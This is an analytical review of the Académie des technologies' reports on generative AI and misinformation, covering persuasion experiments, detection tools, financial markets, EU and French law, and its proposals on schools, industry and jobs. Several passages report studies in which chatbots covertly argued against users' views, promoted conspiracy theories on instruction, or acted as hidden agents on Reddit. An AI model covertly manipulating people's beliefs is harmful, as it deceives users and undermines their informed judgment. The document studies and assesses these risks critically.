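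Election studies support the same conclusion. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) covers experiments in four countries and reports that opposition voters shifted by ten points or more in many cases.

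The participants in these studies had all agreed to take part and were given a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single conversation by 21. Since nobody can force users into an openly persuasive conversation, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy.

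That fits what observers see outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working in real campaigns, even though every party and intelligence agency can buy it. Covert campaigns are hard to observe, and experiments that imitate them raise ethical problems. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), for example, examines a field experiment that used hidden AI agents on Reddit and ended early amid accusations of unethical research. Still, two years on, the academy's caution looks right, though for a slightly different reason than it gave. AI can change minds and behaviour when people talk to it, but it is uncertain how often they will talk to a system set up to mislead them.

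### "Curative AI"

The academy calls AI a *phármakon*, the Greek word for both poison and remedy. Its best example of the remedy is a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Curien and colleagues say the model was specially trained for this, but the researchers only gave it instructions.

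Instructions can also make the same model promote conspiracy theories. In a follow-up study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. Across 3,996 Americans, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted the AI *more* after it had promoted the conspiracy. But telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make one, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. Developers can therefore do much to address the problem, at least for models whose instructions they control.

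Most of the academy's discussion of curative AI concerns detection. Its main European example is vera.ai, a project launched in September 2022 to build multilingual tools for checking text, images, video and sound. Journalists and fact-checkers test the tools, and the news agency AFP is closely involved. Curien and colleagues are frank about the limits in 2024:

- **Images and video:** each detector recognises only certain kinds of fake, and compression, which is everywhere online, makes it less reliable.
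- **Sound:** research started late and lacks money and training data.
- **Text:** detectors do well on long articles in English, but poorly on short messages and in other languages.

Yang and Menczer had already found that the best text detectors of 2023 could not separate the bots they studied from human accounts. They suggest looking for coordination instead, because the bots followed one another in a dense and suspiciously regular pattern. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) also examines what accounts do, which does not depend on how well they write.

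People have become less able to detect synthetic media by eye. In 2024 the academy reported a European assessment that synthetic sound was the greatest danger because people could still recognise most artificial images and videos. By September 2026, Simon (2026) mentioned AI video that viewers cannot tell from real footage as routine news in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

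False alarms, which the academy mentions only for video, will remain a problem even with better detectors. If 100 items in 10,000 are fake, a tool that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine items, so about five in six warnings will be wrong. That error rate is tolerable for a fact-checker who looks at each flagged item, but not for a platform that labels content automatically for millions of users. This matters for the "artificiality score" that the academy wants platforms to display.

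Detecting synthetic content shows where it came from, not whether it is true. Curien and colleagues regret that researchers have worked much less on recognising signs of manipulation than on detecting synthetic content. They insist that a person make the final judgement.

Marking content at the source avoids some of these errors. An industry coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft has developed a standard for recording where a file came from, and the main platforms have adopted Adobe's symbol for AI-made content. The academy notes that the scheme is voluntary and easy to evade, and that adding a false mark to a genuine image is even easier. Even accurate labels may do little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had proved persuasive on them. A label had little effect, but telling people that the chatbot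 was trying to persuade them weakened persuasion on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose therefore helps more than disclosing that it is AI, but manipulators are unlikely to disclose their purpose voluntarily.

The academy blames the slow progress of curative AI more on money than on technology. Companies invest billions in language models, while European governments struggle to find a few tens of millions for tools against disinformation. More funding would help with audio and less common languages, but it would not remove some of the other obstacles the academy lists. Short texts contain few clues, and makers of fakes can download open-source detectors and adjust their work until the detectors miss it.

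### Financial markets

Markets are useful to study because a false report can visibly change prices within minutes. According to Curien and colleagues, a forged announcement of accounting fraud at the construction group Vinci, which required no generative AI, cut the company's share price by 19% on 22 November 2016, from €61.81 to €49.93, before trading stopped. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered American share prices by 0.3%, which Bloomberg called the first case of an artificial image moving the stock market. One company's shares and a whole market are hard to compare, but these cases suggest that a plausible claim about money can matter more than an impressive fake.

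The academy expects AI to help manipulators write false reports, imitate executives' voices and faces, and fake enthusiasm for a share. Cryptocurrencies are especially exposed to "pump and dump" schemes, in which organisers drive up a price, then sell to latecomers, who are left with the loss. The botnet that Yang and Menczer found was promoting cryptocurrencies, although they did not show that it moved prices.

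Some of the academy's other financial examples have little to do with misinformation. A faulty software update at a trading firm and the "flash crash" of 2010, which began with a very large sell order, show how fast automated markets can fall. They would be relevant if trading programs reacted to fake news before anyone could check it, but the academy gives no case of this. It names commercial products that monitor trades, news and social media for anomalies as a defence, but gives no figures on how much manipulation they catch.

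## What the academy recommends on regulation, education, work and industry

Published studies do not establish how much harm false information does, and they give little guidance on how to reduce it. The academy therefore bases its recommendations mainly on legal analysis, hearings and its members' experience in industry. These sources are good evidence of what the law allows and what institutions could do, but weaker evidence that a measure would work. Curien and colleagues report no trial of any of the six proposals they made in 2024.

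### A solid legal framework with two gaps

Curien and colleagues consider Europe ahead of other regions in regulating online disinformation. They start from freedom of expression, which protects even ideas that shock people. False statements are not illegal in themselves, and a general ban meant to protect democracy could weaken it. Regulators should therefore look at who spreads a claim, how, and with what effects. The law may tolerate a conspiracy theory from an ordinary citizen but punish an organised network that uses it to manipulate opinion.

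French law already punishes some falsehoods because of their context, such as false news that changes votes. The penal code also punishes anyone who publishes a montage of a person's words or image without that person's consent, unless it is obviously a montage or labelled as one. The academy quotes this rule but omits a sentence, added in May 2024, that extends it to images and speech generated by an algorithm, so its account understates how strong the law on deepfakes already was.

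In 2018 France passed a law against the manipulation of information. It required large platforms to act against false information that could disturb public order or distort a vote, but set no precise penalties for those that failed to. The law of May 2024 repealed this requirement because the DSA now governs platforms. The 2018 law's fast court procedure remains. In the three months before a national election, a judge has 48 hours to decide whether to stop the deliberate, massive spread of false information by artificial or automated means.

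Under the DSA, very large platforms choose their own measures to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission and national regulators review those measures, and the Commission can fine a platform that does too little. Curien and colleagues compare this with the rules on money laundering, which leave detection to private companies under state supervision. They consider supervision essential because false information can bring platforms advertising revenue. They also favour searching for coordinated fake accounts, which a platform can suspend under its own terms of use without deciding whether what they post is true.

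The academy overstates the DSA's requirements when it says platforms must flag fake content. The article it quotes only lists visible marking among the measures a platform may take. Information-sharing between platforms also depends on a voluntary code from 2022, which X (formerly Twitter) left in 2023. The Commission made the code an official code of conduct under the DSA in 2025, but signing remains voluntary.

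The AI Act adds two transparency duties. Providers of generative AI must build in a way to mark its output. Those who use it must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The academy does not mention that this text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers whose systems were already on the market should have until 2 February 2027 to add the marks. It did not propose delaying the duty to disclose deepfakes.

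Viginum looks for campaigns that make manifestly inaccurate or misleading factual claims, involve a foreign state or organisation, spread online deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. After hearing the head of Viginum, the working group called for more resources and latitude to fight foreign interference. It declined to choose between merging Viginum with the national cybersecurity agency, Anssi, and making it an agency in its own right, which Viginum prefers.

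The academy finds two gaps in this framework. Users cannot see how artificial a viral item is, and no criminal offence specifically covers foreign disinformation campaigns. Two of the six proposals address these gaps, and the other four concern schools, research and the media. In June 2026 the academy repeated some of its 2024 recommendations, which suggests it did not think they had been carried out.

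### ChatPedia for schools

ChatPedia would be a generative AI tool that teachers and pupils use and improve together, much as volunteers improve Wikipedia. The ministry of education would encourage its development. From the first year of the *lycée*, at about age 15, teachers would keep their usual methods but divide the class into groups. Each group would question an open-source French-language model on the same subject in its own way, and the class would then criticise the answers together. Pupils could learn to tell true answers from merely plausible ones without directing their criticism at the teacher.

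Curien and colleagues see no point in banning generative AI for homework, since pupils already use it. They want training for teachers of every subject. They also report, based on discussions with pupils rather than a survey, that *lycée* pupils now regard AI as an assistant that knows everything, but that these pupils cannot get the help they want from it.

The classroom exercise needs only a model and a trained teacher, but the shared tool would be much harder to run. An LLM learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless its developer collects the text and trains the model on it, yet Curien and colleagues assume that it learns from every exchange. Somebody would have to check the pupils' corrections, protect their personal data and pay for the retraining. The academy does not say who would do this work or estimate its cost.

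The ministry has since taken a different approach. In February 2025 it announced an AI assistant for teachers, and in June it published a framework that allows supervised use of AI in class from about age 13, but neither measure gives pupils a model to improve.

### Statistics, scientific expertise and editorial lines

France has public bodies that measure its population, land and weather, but none that describes life online. Curien and colleagues propose a statistical database, perhaps run by the statistics institute Insee and the computer science institute Inria. It would combine platform data with data on offline behaviour such as voting, vaccination and assaults, so that researchers could study whether online and offline behaviour affect each other.

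The main difficulty is establishing cause. If anti-vaccine posts and refusals to vaccinate rose in the same region, either could have caused the other, or a local scandal could have caused both. Following the same people online and offline would help, but it would raise serious privacy problems. Researchers also couldn't follow how individuals vote, because ballots are secret, so they would have to use surveys or local results.

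The DSA has improved access to the online data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The academy's proposal would still be useful, because platform data alone cannot show what people do offline.

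The third proposal is a committee on scientific and technical information, attached to Arcom. It would draw on the nearly one thousand members of the national academies to promote ethical standards in science reporting, publish criticism and praise, and run studies and training. Curien and colleagues want it because they think broadcasters and social networks too often relay the views of alarmist experts, which leads politicians to stop useful experiments. They offer no measurements to support this claim.

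Their model is the British Science Media Centre, an independent charity that puts journalists in touch with scientists. A committee attached to a regulator would find it harder to win trust. The academy opposes an official reliability rating for news sources for a similar reason. It argues that people would suspect whoever awarded the rating of censorship or of serving some interest. The committee would not label content, but it would judge how the media report on technology, and some academy members work in the industries concerned. Curien and colleagues do warn that private interests could infiltrate the committee, and that experts could invoke "sound science" to oppose any precaution until someone proves harm.

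The fourth proposal is an observatory of "artificial publishing", which the state secretariat for digital affairs and AI could set up. It would ask the most popular LLMs standard questions about gender, ethnicity, religion and political controversies, and publish an analysis every year. The hardest part would be choosing the questions and deciding what counts as a neutral answer. Developers could also train their models on questions they had seen before, and they update models too often for an annual report to stay current. Publishing the raw answers throughout the year would keep the results more current and let critics check the observatory's judgments.

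Official tests of bias can also become political. In July 2025, a US executive order against "woke AI" made ideological neutrality a condition for federal purchases of LLMs. France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security in January 2025, but it focuses on security and reliability, not political leanings.

### The artificiality score

The fifth proposal would require very large platforms to display a score on any content that passes a certain level of virality. The score would give the probability that a machine generated the content and the probability that networks of fake accounts helped spread it. Curien and colleagues want Arcom, working with Viginum and Anssi, to propose the tool, and the Commission to make it compulsory under the DSA. Publishers could contest their scores, and judges could treat a score as one piece of evidence of bad faith.

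False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 viral items (5%) are AI-made, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. It flags 45 of the 50 AI-made items and 95 of the 950 others. Only 45 of the 140 flagged items, about 32%, are AI-made.

A platform that displayed "90%" beside a flagged item would therefore mislead its users, because the probability that the item is AI-made is 32%. The platform cannot calculate that probability without estimating how common AI-made items are. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to about 83%. If half of all viral items were AI-made, 90% of the items flagged by the original detector would be AI-made, but such items would by then be ordinary.

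The probability concerning fake accounts is likely to be more useful. Machine generation is poor evidence of bad faith, because a charity can illustrate an honest appeal with an AI image and a propagandist can use a genuine photograph. A network of fake accounts is much better evidence, and platforms hold the data needed to find one. The AI Act's disclosure duties cover only how content was made, so they do not replace this part of the score. The working group heard from only one of the very large platforms that would have to calculate the score, Google.

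### Penalties for disinformation that benefits a foreign power

The sixth proposal would make it a crime to run a campaign of false information aimed at the public in the service of a foreign power. The penal code already punishes anyone who gives such information to French civil or military authorities, but that rule does not cover campaigns aimed at the public. Curien and colleagues propose the same penalties for the new offence, seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000. Their executive summary places the change in the defence code, but the article they draft belongs in the penal code.

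To protect freedom of expression, the offence would require a prosecutor to prove conditions close to those that define Viginum's mission, including deliberate, massive and automated distribution. Proving them would be much harder than detecting a suspicious campaign, because the organisers are often abroad and the best evidence of who directs them may be secret. Curien and colleagues acknowledge that so many conditions would limit the offence in practice. They suggest examining whether to widen it, after the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, has considered whether this would be constitutional.

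A law of July 2024 had already increased the penalties for existing offences against people or property when committed on behalf of a foreign power, but it did not make a disinformation campaign an offence in itself.

### Practical advice and the gap on jobs

The academy's advice to companies dates mainly from 2023. In its text on trust that year, it recommended combining trust in AI with data and knowledge of the trade. This advice covers AI in general, but it suits LLMs well because someone who knows the trade can recognise a plausible mistake. On generative AI, Curien and colleagues found that the advice available to professional users was little better than telling them to keep trying prompts until one works.

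The academy says very little about what AI will do to jobs. In the 2024 report, Curien and colleagues say that AI can take over repetitive back-office tasks in finance, such as merging documents, and free staff for more strategic work. They do not estimate how many jobs this would eliminate or create, or consider whether employers would use the time saved to cut staff.

The academy's work on employment has concentrated on public efforts to raise employment and train people for industry, including apprenticeships and reforms of vocational schools, which Nogué (2025) discussed in *Marché de l'emploi et performance industrielle*. Another session, on AI in companies, followed in 2025, and the academy's annual seminar that year touched on the labour market, but none of these amounts to an adopted position on AI and jobs.

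### Education technology and skills

The academy began its study of education technology in March 2021, during the Covid pandemic and twenty months before the release of ChatGPT. It heard from people in higher education and very large companies. The press release for the Académie des technologies' *Les technologies de l'éducation (EdTech) dans l'enseignement supérieur et la formation professionnelle* (2025) reports their unanimous view that purely digital training is neither feasible nor desirable. Students who have access to information do not necessarily absorb it or know how to put it in context, and they also develop through contact with one another.

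Most of the eight findings and recommendations concern digital tools in general. The academy wants education specialists to evaluate how these tools affect learning, perhaps starting with PowerPoint, and to study the unexpected ways students use them. It says institutions should plan for teachers, administrators and computer systems together. Smaller firms could share online courses supported by local tutors. The academy acknowledges that it did not properly cover training for people in difficulty, returning to work or changing careers.

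The press release mentions AI only in passing, as a tool for simulation. In the full report, the Académie des technologies gives generative AI a one-page addendum after the conclusions. The main findings therefore barely cover students who can have AI write their assignments. The call for evaluation still applies, and it is more urgent for generative AI, which can do students' exercises for them, than for tools that deliver lessons.

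The academy's opinion on training and skills to 2050 belongs to its 2025 series on future industries. The series grew out of the 2024 seminar, which the Académie des technologies' *Rapport annuel 2024* presents as a way to combine all its members' expertise. The academy says the twelve opinions cover what France and Europe must develop now for reindustrialisation, sovereignty and lower carbon emissions. The series therefore presents skills as an industrial need, which is a separate question from what happens to workers whose skills AI replaces. Another opinion in the series, on autonomous vehicles and robots, concerns AI in general.

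### Industry and sovereignty

The 2025 report on digital twins is the academy's most detailed recent text on AI in industry. A digital twin combines a simulation with data from the real object or process, often in real time. A manufacturer can use one to test a design before building it or to predict when a machine will need maintenance. AI can find patterns in the data that the simulation's equations miss. The report's discussion of AI is mostly about AI in general rather than chatbots or text generation.

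The Académie des technologies makes five recommendations:

- rely on the leading French and European companies to secure sovereignty;
- create a sovereign European cloud so that large supply chains can use digital twins;
- help designers and users to adopt the technology;
- define a curriculum for the next generation of engineers;
- fund research on AI for digital twins that combines data with scientific models.

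The cloud matters because a manufacturer and its subcontractors have to share designs and production data, and they may not want to store these with a provider subject to foreign law. But a European cloud would still depend largely on chips designed in the United States. Relying on the leading firms could also leave small subcontractors dependent on one supplier's software, unless the firms agree on common interfaces, as the academy also wants them to.

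*Les jumeaux numériques* (Benveniste, Caseau and colleagues, 2025) has contributors with direct experience of the subject, including Patrick Johnson of Dassault Systèmes, a French company that sells digital twin software. His experience is valuable on technical questions, but a recommendation to rely on leading French firms would also benefit his employer, and the assembly's vote does not remove that interest.

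In its April 2026 slides, *Industrie du futur*, the Académie des technologies names digital twins, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and recycling as the three features of future industry. It recommends AI and "generative design" for additive manufacturing. Generative design software searches for shapes that meet requirements such as strength and weight. It does not necessarily use generative AI, and engineers used it before LLMs.

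The academy has also discussed sovereignty in research. *Intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la technologie* (Groth, Maestro and Matlosz, 2024) presents a report by European academies to the Commission. The academy belongs to one of the networks behind the report. Paul Groth, who co-wrote it, said that large American and Chinese companies control most of the available computing power. The report recommended large investments in infrastructure, standards that make results reproducible, rules that can evolve, and respect for European values.

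Public money for AI has been slow to arrive, and a sovereign cloud would need steadier funding. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, reports in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state programmed €1.1 billion for the national AI strategy for 2023–2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35% of the funds by the end of June 2025. It adds that the state had to move money to generative AI, which it had not anticipated before ChatGPT.

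Other bodies have reached similar conclusions. In *Souveraineté numérique*, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique finds a critical dependence on foreign suppliers, fragmented government action and French alternatives that struggle to grow large enough. French and German business leaders put digital infrastructure first among their themes in the *Rapport sur l'avancement vers un écosystème européen de l'IA souverain et compétitif* (2026), from the Dialogue franco-allemand des dirigeants sur l'intelligence artificielle pour l'industrie.

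### Two other French reports from 2024

The French AI Commission, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, went much further than the academy on public investment and jobs in its March 2024 report. It proposed investing about €5 billion a year for five years and estimated that AI could directly replace about 5% of jobs in a country like France. The academy supports one of the commission's ideas, a national programme of public debates about AI.

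In November 2024, a month before the academy reported, the parliamentary science office called for international governance of AI, a European industry less dependent on foreign companies, and talks between the state, employers and unions about AI at work. The academy's proposals on misinformation are more specific and include a draft article for the penal code, but the academy offers no comparable plan for workers.
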